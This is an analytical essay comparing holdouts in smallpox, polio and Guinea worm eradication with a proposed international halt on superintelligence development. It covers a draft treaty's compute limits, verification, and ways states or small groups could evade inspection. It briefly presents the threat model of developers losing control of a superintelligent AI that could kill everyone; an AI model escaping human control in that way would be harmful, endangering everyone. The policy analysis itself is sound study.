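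In the Blue Nile gorge and parts of the Ogaden, Ethiopia's government had agreed to the programme but could not get the teams in. Programme staff hired local people, relied on the consent of guerrillas, as they had in Eritrea, vaccinated around the edges of closed areas, and went in when fighting eased. They were also lucky that the disease was smallpox, which apparently died out in some villages that no team had reached.

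An approach that works on one kind of holdout can be useless against another. Pressure on a minister might end a refusal, but it could not have given eradication teams access to the gorge.

### The weakest link

The American economist Jack Hirshleifer described the underlying problem in 1983 with an imaginary round island. Each resident owns a slice of it and builds the sea wall along his stretch of coast. A flood comes in over the lowest section, so everyone's safety depends on whoever builds the lowest wall. Economists call this kind of shared protection a weakest-link good.

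The economist Scott Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, applied the idea to infectious disease. A country eliminates a disease when the immune share of its population, p, reaches the immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R₀. Eradication requires every country to reach it:

min(p₁, p₂, …, p_N) ≥ 1 − 1/R₀

Barrett puts R₀ for polio, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune, at about 6, which means that 83 per cent of people must be immune to stop transmission. If 99 countries immunise 95 per cent of their people and one immunises 70 per cent, the average is almost 95 per cent, but polio survives in that one country. *Economics of eradication vs control of infectious diseases* (Barrett, 2004) applies the same reasoning to smaller places. Eradication depends on the place where conditions are worst, which the paper suggests might be the Nigerian state of Kano for polio.

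In Barrett's model, countries can settle into either of two situations. In one, they all vaccinate enough to keep the disease down, but none makes the final effort because the others would reinfect it. In the other, they all eliminate the disease. The second is not always stable. By eliminating the disease, the last infected country would end it for everyone, but that country considers only its own benefit, which may be less than the cost.

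Suppose ten countries are free of a disease and one is not. Each of the ten still pays for vaccination and border checks, and would save $3 million if the disease disappeared. Ending it in the last country would cost $12 million and be worth $4 million to that country. The country would lose $8 million if it acted alone, so it does nothing, although the eleven countries together would gain $22 million.

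If the ten pay the last country $8 million, it breaks even and they keep $22 million of their $30 million in savings. If they pay $29 million, they still come out $1 million ahead. Any sum between $8 million and $30 million leaves both sides better off, and the last country can hold out for a high price because no other country can deliver the result in its place. Its refusal mattered less while several countries were still infected, since the ten would have had to go on vaccinating anyway.

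The ten may also fail to raise the money. None of them would spend $8 million to save $3 million, so at least three must contribute, and each would prefer the others to pay. A rich country that stood to save $10 million would gain by paying the whole $8 million itself.

Smallpox partly fits this pattern. The disease was mild in Ethiopia and the country had worse problems, so Ethiopia gained little from eradication and outsiders paid most of the bill. The Somali minister who wanted $2 million before allowing a national search may have been using the same bargaining power, though the campaign did eventually cost that much.

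The theory explains the donors' behaviour less well. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, argues that they should not have been tempted to leave one another to pay, yet raising the money was hard. All donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash during the programme's first seven years. Barrett estimates the benefits at about 90 times the costs in the earlier paper and more than 400 times in the later one, and either figure should have made the decision to give easy.

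The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker that can carry out what it decides. This describes Ethiopia's Ministry of Health in 1968 quite well, but not the gorge, where nobody could have ended smallpox in return for any amount of money. Payment is also a poor answer to concealment, since other countries cannot offer to pay for ending an epidemic they do not know about.

### Somalia's polio outbreak and Maalin's death

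In 2013 polio returned to Somalia after nearly six years. Brieger (2013), citing US public radio in *Disease Eradication*, reported 73 cases by late July, compared with 59 in the rest of the world. The virus had come from Nigeria and had already reached Somali refugee camps in Kenya.

In 1977 Somalia's government could assign party workers to the smallpox campaign in every district. In 2013 the government directed the polio vaccination campaigns but did not control large parts of the country. Al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, held much of the south and centre and barred vaccinators from entering. Some of the most recent polio cases were in areas the vaccinators could not reach.

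Ali Maow Maalin, the last person to catch smallpox naturally, was working on this outbreak. According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Remembering Ali Maalin* (2018), he had helped end a Somali polio outbreak in 2005 and was a district polio officer for the WHO. He told parents who refused the vaccine how he had caught smallpox. When vaccinators came, he had been afraid of the needle and held his arm as if he had already had the injection. He said he wanted to help make sure that Somalia "would not be the last place with polio too". He died suddenly on 22 July 2013 in Merca district, aged 59.

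The polio outbreak grew to nearly 200 cases in Somalia and spread to Ethiopia and Kenya. Al-Shabaab never opened its territory to the campaign, so vaccinators set up posts on the roads leading out and vaccinated older children and adults as well as infants. Somalia had its last case of wild polio in August 2014. The method resembled the vaccination around the rim of the Blue Nile gorge, and in both cases it is hard to say how much of the success was due to vaccination and how much to the virus running out of people to infect.

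### Why polio is harder to find and stop

Smallpox, even in its mild form, usually caused a rash that a searcher could recognise. Most people infected with polio have no symptoms, and only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. Somalia's nearly 200 paralytic cases therefore imply about 40,000 infections.

Few polio infections cause paralysis, which greatly weakens the evidence from a search that finds no cases. If each infection has a one-in-200 chance of causing paralysis, a chain of 100 infections has a 61 per cent chance of paralysing nobody (0.995¹⁰⁰). That chance falls to 5 per cent only after about 600 infections. A team could therefore visit every camp in a desert and miss polio completely, even if nobody hid a patient.

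The polio campaign also tests sewage for the virus. According to the WHO's *Polio Global update* (2025), Pakistan had one case of wild polio in 2021 but 65 positive sewage samples. Sewage tests are most useful in towns with drains, and much less useful for detecting the virus in scattered villages or among nomads.

Polio vaccination is also harder than smallpox vaccination was. One successful smallpox vaccination protected a person for years, so a vaccinator who got into a closed village needed to meet each person only once. Polio vaccine takes several doses. If each dose protected half the children not yet immune, one visit to every child would bring immunity to 50 per cent, two visits to 75 per cent and three to 88 per cent, so only the third would pass the 83 per cent threshold. Protection per dose varies from place to place and can be lower where other gut infections are common. Babies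 born after the last visit need a further round. A polio campaign therefore needs repeated access, which an armed group can withdraw between visits.

A closed area can also have new polio outbreaks after the wild virus has gone, because the oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus. If many children are unvaccinated, this virus can pass from child to child and eventually regain the ability to paralyse. Somalia has had no wild polio since 2014, but ReliefWeb (2026) lists two vaccine-derived cases there in 2025 and one early in 2026. Yemen, another country at war, had 30 in 2025.

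### Afghanistan and Pakistan

Afghanistan and Pakistan are the only countries where wild polio is still endemic. The table uses WHO figures through 2024. For 2025, the case totals come from VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026), and the sewage results come from ReliefWeb.

| Year | Cases, Afghanistan | Cases, Pakistan | Positive sewage samples, Afghanistan | Positive sewage samples, Pakistan |
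|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 21 | 12 | 83 | 141 |
| 2019 | 29 | 147 | 60 | 405 |
| 2020 | 56 | 84 | 49 | 455 |
| 2021 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 65 |
| 2022 | 2 | 20 | 22 | 41 |
| 2023 | 6 | 6 | 62 | 127 |
| 2024 | 25 | 74 | 124 | 649 |
| 2025 | 21 | 31 | 75 | 651 |

By late October 2026 the WHO had counted 42 polio cases in Afghanistan for the year. In early November IANS's *Pakistan reports ninth polio case from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) cited a figure of 50 for Afghanistan from the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*. Pakistan confirmed its 12th case on 4 December, according to Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026). Even with the lower Afghan figure, the two countries have passed their combined total of 52 for 2025. The 2026 count may rise because cases take time to confirm. In late November 2025 the WHO knew of only nine Afghan cases for that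 year, and the total later reached 21.

The Afghan figures are also in dispute. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Reports Six New Polio Cases, 2026 Total Reaches 42* (2026) notes that the country's health ministry had reportedly treated some of the WHO's cases as suspected, not confirmed. This is much less serious than Somalia's concealment of cases in 1976, when a hospital kept a secret register of more than 500 patients.

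In Afghanistan, the Taliban were insurgents until 2021 and restricted or banned vaccination in the areas they held, where the government in Kabul could not overrule them. They took power in August 2021 and soon agreed to let house-to-house polio campaigns resume after a halt of more than three years. The newsletter *Update on Polio Eradication* reported that the campaigns would start on 8 November and were expected to reach more than 3.3 million children in areas that had been closed. The Taliban could now allow or stop campaigns throughout the country, and in September 2024 they stopped vaccinators from going house to house. ABC Color's *Los talibanes vacunan a 12,8 millones de niños contra la polio* (2026) dates the suspension to October.

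The Taliban's refusal is partial, because they still run polio campaigns. In November 2026 they set out to vaccinate about 13 million children, and asked religious scholars and tribal leaders to help. But parents have had to bring their children to mosques and other fixed sites. Kamal Shah, a former UNICEF officer, says in VOA's *Polio vaccination campaign begins in Afghanistan, as cases surge* (2026) that many families cannot do this, and that there are too few women vaccinators. Displaced and nomadic families are the most likely to miss vaccination, as they were in the Horn of Africa.

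The case counts support Shah's view that the ban made things worse, but they do not prove it. Afghan cases rose in 2024, but the ban covered only the last months of that year, and Pakistan's cases rose more steeply without such a ban. Afghan cases fell slightly in 2025, the first full year of the ban. The better evidence is from 2026, when Afghan cases at least doubled while Pakistan's fell by more than half.

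Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan officials blame refugees returning from Pakistan. Returning families could have carried the virus, since all 32 positive sewage samples that ReliefWeb lists for early 2026 came from Pakistan. But the virus has also travelled the other way. IANS reports that the virus in three cases from Pakistan's Khyber district had genetic links to Afghanistan. Ethiopia and Somalia had a similar argument in 1976, when each government saw the other as the source of smallpox. Because the WHO treats Afghanistan and Pakistan as a single area of transmission, vaccinating people at the border is more important than settling who is to blame.

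Pakistan's government supports vaccination but cannot protect its vaccinators everywhere. Ten of its 12 polio cases in 2026 were in the north-western province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) reports a WHO estimate that teams had not reached about 250,000 children in the south of that province, mainly because of insecurity. In the first week of November, gunmen in the province kidnapped a vaccination supervisor and four polio workers, and killed two policemen on their way to guard a team.

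Somali guerrillas in 1976 sometimes attacked government buildings but left the smallpox staff next door alone, whereas militants in Pakistan have targeted polio vaccinators. Some spread the claim that the vaccine causes infertility, and the CIA gave them a stronger argument against vaccination campaigns in 2011 by using a sham vaccination programme in its search for Osama bin Laden. Vaccinators need police guards because of the attacks, but the guards are also targets, and their presence links the campaign to one side of the conflict, a problem the teams in Gojam also had.

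In 2012 Hafiz Gul Bahadur, a militant commander in Pakistan, used his bargaining power as a holdout by banning polio vaccination in North Waziristan until the United States stopped its drone strikes. No health agency could meet that demand. In the example of the ten countries, the last country asks only for money, and the others can split the payment.

In August 2026 the WHO extended its temporary travel measures against polio for another three months. These measures can push a government to do more, but they give militants no reason to let vaccinators through.

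Karachi, Pakistan's largest city, is an important reservoir of poliovirus even though the government controls it, so it does not fit any of the three kinds. The WHO's emergency committee blamed the quality of the vaccination work there and saw only early signs of improvement after an audit. More access to Khyber Pakhtunkhwa would not solve Karachi's problem.

### Guinea worm and the ceasefire in Sudan

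People catch Guinea worm by drinking water that contains water fleas carrying the larvae. Ten to 14 months later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through a painful blister, usually on the leg. If the patient cools the wound in a pond, the worm releases new larvae into the water. No drug or vaccine exists for the disease. Volunteers teach people to filter water through cloth and keep patients out of ponds, and they pay rewards for reports of cases, as the smallpox campaign did.

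The Carter Center, founded by the former US president Jimmy Carter and his wife Rosalynn, leads the campaign. In 1995 Carter persuaded Sudan's government and the rebels in the south to stop fighting so that health workers could get in. The truce lasted nearly six months. Health workers handed out water filters, vaccinated children and reached villages that no programme had visited.

The truce did not end Guinea worm in Sudan. Someone infected on the first day of the truce would have shown no symptoms until months after it ended. The war continued until the peace agreement of 2005, and what is now South Sudan still had more than 20,000 cases in 2006. By 2025 it had two. Most of the decline followed the peace agreement, so long-term access probably achieved far more than the truce. Still, the truce showed that two armies would stop fighting for a health campaign. It also suited Guinea worm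 better than it would have suited polio, because villagers who had learned to filter water could keep doing so after the health workers left.

Guinea worm caused an estimated 3.5 million human cases in the mid-1980s. The Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026) reports 10 in 2025, the latest full count and the lowest ever, down from 15 in 2024. CBS News' *A year after Jimmy Carter's death, the disease he swore to eradicate* (2026) places four of the 2025 cases in Chad, four in Ethiopia and two in South Sudan.

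Animals are now the larger obstacle. Smallpox had no animal host, but Guinea worm also infects dogs and other animals, which can put larvae back into the water. The country figures in El Nuevo Día's *El mundo se acerca a la erradicación del gusano de Guinea humano* (2026) add up to 683 animal infections in 2025, including 445 in Cameroon, 147 in Chad and 70 in Angola. Chad's total fell by 47 per cent, but the overall number rose slightly.

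Guinea worm eradication now requires every country to go three years without human or animal infections, according to Mediafax's *Boala viermelui de Guineea, aproape eradicată*. It lists six countries that still await certification: Angola, Chad, Ethiopia, Mali, Sudan and South Sudan. The WHO had already certified Cameroon, yet Cameroon had almost two-thirds of the world's known animal infections. Sudan reported no infections in 2025, but it has been in another civil war since 2023, so its report is much weaker evidence that the disease is gone than the same report from a country at peace.

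### Negotiated access or better tools

People who put access first can point out that polio vaccine has already ended wild polio in nearly every country, including some very poor ones. Southern Afghanistan and southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa lack vaccinators going door to door. Shah's criticism of the ban on house-to-house vaccination is an argument of this kind. The smallpox campaign in the Horn also supports this view. The Ethiopian programme used the same vaccine and needles everywhere, but Eritrea and the Blue Nile gorge differed in whether staff could get in and whether people would accept them.

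The history of smallpox eradication also supports the case for better tools, since two people could protect a remote village in one visit. A polio vaccine that worked as well after a single dose would let vaccinators provide lasting protection during a brief truce. If the vaccine virus also could not revert to a form that causes disease, it would not risk starting new outbreaks in closed areas. For Guinea worm, Adam Weiss, who directs the Carter Center's programme, wants tests that detect infection before symptoms appear, particularly in animals. Owners could then keep an infected dog away from water before the worm emerged.

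The two sides disagree less than it seems, because better tools reduce how much access a campaign has to negotiate. For polio, access still looks more urgent. A single-dose vaccine would help where teams can visit only rarely, but not where vaccinators cannot reach children at all. For Guinea worm, tools have become more important relative to access since 1995. Negotiation can get a health worker into a village in Mali or Sudan, but it cannot keep dogs out of ponds, and most known infections are now in animals.

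## Holdouts in a campaign to stop dangerous AI development

A worldwide halt on dangerous AI development would face the same weakest-link problem as eradication, because one project anywhere could cause the harm that every other country had agreed to avoid. People who want a halt worry mainly about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. They think its developers might lose control of it and that it could kill everyone. Governments could refuse to join a halt, join and cheat, or lack control of the place where a project was running. Today, the largest of these problems is probably that a powerful state would refuse to join, and the smallest is probably that a project would run in a place no government controls.

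### A draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of superintelligence, has published a draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

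The main limit is on training, in which computers repeatedly adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would have covered models already in use in 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models, but developers could add no more than 10²³ operations of further training to them.

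A limit on chips would help enforce the limit on training. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their maximum speed, they would need four years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only about two weeks to perform 10²². The chip limit would therefore help enforce the outright ban much more than the monitoring of smaller runs.

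Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into making training more efficient. They dislike this part of their plan, but expect that without it, developers would reach forbidden capabilities with less and less computing power.

### States that refuse

Under the draft, a state that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. Members could offer it security and the use of AI infrastructure if it joined, and impose sanctions if it did not. If it still tried to build superintelligence, they could take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Every member would have to assist reasonable measures of this kind, or at least not obstruct them.

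Much of this is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty, North Korea left it, and all four acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues want stronger terms because they believe a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

Most countries import their AI chips, so cutting off the supply could work well against them, but it would not work against the United States or China. The draft gives each of them a veto in the coalition's governing council, and if either refused to join, there would be no coalition to pressure anyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up.

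Outsiders could pay for most of the work against smallpox in the last infected countries, which were poor and gained nothing from keeping the disease. The states that could wreck a halt on AI development are rich and have nuclear weapons. A government that expected AI to bring it military or economic dominance might turn down any sum the others could raise, and using force against it could start a nuclear war.

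Any one country can block an agreement in the recent talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, because the talks take place under a convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus. In November 2026 seven countries proposed negotiating binding rules. The meeting agreed only to spend two more years working on a possible accord, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by starting with a council of two governments, which makes decisions easier to reach only if both want the same thing.

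### States that cheat

A member that cheated would need chips, electricity, buildings and staff, and inspectors could look for all of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several overlapping checks. Suppliers' records or satellite images, including infrared ones that show heat, could reveal an undeclared data centre. Inspectors could compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites, and cameras could show whether anyone moved the chips.

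Monitors would also need to know what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal technical methods do not exist yet, but that physical inspection can often replace them. Governments would then have to admit foreign inspectors to some of their most sensitive buildings.

The draft makes it easier to act on a violation once inspectors find one. Unauthorised development that breaks the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what the developers intended. This could also turn a minor breach into a major confrontation.

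Whistleblowers could expose a project that left few physical traces. If every insider had an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it, a project with 100 insiders would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure, and one with 20 insiders a 33 per cent chance. These figures are illustrative, and they are too high if all the insiders fear the same punishment.

Somalia's hidden epidemic came to light partly because the disease spread to Kenya. A secret AI project would not spread across borders like this during development. If inspectors missed the preparations, other countries might learn of the project only when its owners used the resulting AI or lost control of it.

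Suspicion could also end an agreement even if everyone was keeping it. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume the other is hiding chips. They accept that leaders might weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Territory that no government controls

Scher and colleagues name two main threats to their proposed agreement: countries that don't join and secret state-backed projects in countries that do. Neither resembles the problem in the Blue Nile gorge, where the government was willing to act but could not get in. The agreement would require members to prevent forbidden work within their own borders, but a government could not do this in territory it no longer controlled. Enforcement there would have to depend on the controls on chips and, if those failed, on outside intervention.

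This probably matters little at present. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train. To finish in 100 days, a group would need about 23,400 H100s running at half speed, costing some $730 million at 2025 prices. It would also need tens of megawatts of steady power, while the largest AI sites draw hundreds. Scher and colleagues believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world have the skills to contribute to this research, and few of them would want to work in a war zone. War and bad roads protected smallpox by keeping vaccinators out, but they would seriously hinder anyone running a data centre.

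Open-weight models weaken this argument. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can copy a model after someone else has paid for the expensive part of its training. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and no treaty could recall every copy. The copies in circulation would be only as capable as the best model published before a halt began, which Scher and colleagues give as a reason not to wait. They argue that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control the use of AI as well as its training.

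A group could also rent computers in another country over the internet, and would then need no chips and little power of its own. But that country's government could require the computers' owner to check who was using them and for what. If the government cooperates, renting is less useful to people in lawless territory than it seems. It is probably more useful to a large state trying to get around limits on chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

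### How fast the computing requirement could fall

The strongest reason to worry about small groups is that training keeps getting more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶/gᵗ after t years. The table shows the result after three years, for 100 days of training at half speed and 2025 chip prices.

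| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed | H100s needed | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 23,400 | $730 million |
| Threefold | 4 × 10²⁴ | 870 | $27 million |
| Sixteenfold | 2 × 10²² | 6 | $0.2 million |

With threefold gains, the project would still break the ban on training and would use more than 50 times as many chips as the draft lets anyone own unmonitored, so inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding it. With sixteenfold gains, it would need only six chips, well under the limit of 16, and nobody would have to declare them. The computation required would fall below the ban's 10²⁴ threshold in a little over four years at the threefold rate, or about 20 months at the sixteenfold rate.

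Coalition members could respond by lowering the limits, but this would work only for a short time. Even at the threefold rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one within three years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring those computers unacceptable even if it were possible. This is their main argument for restricting research.

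The threefold figure is an average over past years, and progress has been uneven. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the average rate. Another invention of that size could come with little warning. The sixteenfold rate is an assumption used to show how much depends on the pace. It would become more plausible if AI systems took over much of the research. A halt that effectively restricted research should bring the rate below the historical average. Some methods that save computing in very large models may save less in small ones.

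Nobody knows how many operations a dangerous capability takes, so the starting figure of 10²⁶ could be far too high or far too low. The example also leaves out cheaper chips, which would help small groups further.

If six chips were ever enough, however, territory without a government would lose most of its importance for a different reason, because anyone could hide a project that small in an ordinary city with reliable power and good internet connections. The problem would then be small groups hiding projects in every country.

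### Where smallpox is a poor guide

Smallpox eradication most resembles a halt on AI development in its vulnerability to a single holdout. One surviving chain of infection could have undone the campaign, as one superintelligence project could undo a halt. But the smallpox campaign could recover from an outbreak, and did so after several false endings, while advocates of a halt believe that recovery might be impossible after even one failure.

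The virus also did not change its behaviour in response to searches. Even a hidden chain of infection had to keep reaching new people or die out, so a long search without cases was good evidence that the virus had gone. A secret AI project, by contrast, could pause during an inspection and resume years later. Developers could also switch to methods that a treaty did not cover. Scher and colleagues define AI broadly because a ban on current techniques alone might encourage researchers to look for others.

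Nobody benefited from smallpox, but AI is useful to nearly everyone who has it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is even partly right, a long halt would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and governments would face growing pressure to end it. The draft treaty is meant to reduce this harm by allowing existing models and specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

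A halt has no natural end point either. Countries could stop vaccinating once smallpox had gone, but people would still know how to build AI, and a halt would probably become harder to enforce as efficiency improved. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have spent several years successfully solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence, and there are strong controls on misuse. These conditions require a judgement about a technology that does not yet exist. The smallpox commissions had the easier task of establishing whether anyone had caught the disease in the past two years.

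### Governments at the end of 2026

Neither the United States nor China is proposing a halt. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to make sure AI "remains under human control".

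Practical cooperation is at an early stage. In September officials discussed an emergency channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but it was not yet working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). They also planned to share ways of testing advanced systems. A halt would need much more trust, but shared testing methods and a working hotline would be a sensible start. Scher and colleagues propose beginning with such confidence-building and transparency measures.

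In Shenzhen Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he thought the technology needed watching. At home his administration relies on a voluntary accord on safety practices that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Some members of Congress want to go much further. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders helped introduce in September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry, as Maura Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

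The United States already uses its control of chips against China, the partner that a halt would need most. In November it signed a declaration with nine other countries on protecting AI supply chains and stopping the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was developing its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China succeeds, cutting off American technology would no longer be enough for a later coalition to stop a state that refused to halt.

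### The laboratories and the argument over a halt

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay is therefore a real sacrifice for one company, but it is far shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

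Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports slowing down but calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that developers can make the technology safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants binding laws for the leading companies instead, because even one company ignoring the rules could endanger the public. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers limits on capability to limits on computing. A regulator could block a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, but he proposes no figures.

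Capability limits would work better as efficiency rises, since they would apply no matter how little computing a model needed. But they would be harder to enforce against a holdout, because a regulator can test only the models it knows about, while chips and power stations are visible from outside.

OpenAI responded the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*. It supports limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people but calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before moving to each new level of capability. OpenAI does not explain what governments would do to a company that broke the rules. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has also warned against handing society over to AI and wants researchers to leave their "default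 path".

Other critics think even a slowdown is unnecessary or suspect. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has disagreed that the industry needs one, though a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to obtain rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts this because companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, while the argument over AI is public. An agreement among companies to slow down might also break competition law, so governments would probably need to order or permit it.

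In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's safety standard is still badly inadequate, and that its race to lead the industry pushes rivals to race too. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

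Whether a halt would do more good than harm depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 15 million deaths a year, about a quarter of the total, and that a halt delayed this by 20 years. The delay would then lead to 300 million deaths, about as many as the expected deaths from a 4 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive. If only those people counted, a halt would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 4 percentage points. Someone who also counted future generations would accept a much smaller reduction, while someone who expected holdouts to defeat the halt would doubt that it could reduce the risk at all.

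Amodei agrees with Scher and colleagues that if the United States alone halted AI development, China would catch up within about a year. Scher and colleagues think that China would join a halt if its leaders understood the danger, and that inspectors could then check compliance well enough. Amodei supports cooperation with China on safety but would keep the export controls. Governments could settle part of this dispute by testing better inspection methods on a few data centres, which they can do without first agreeing to a halt.
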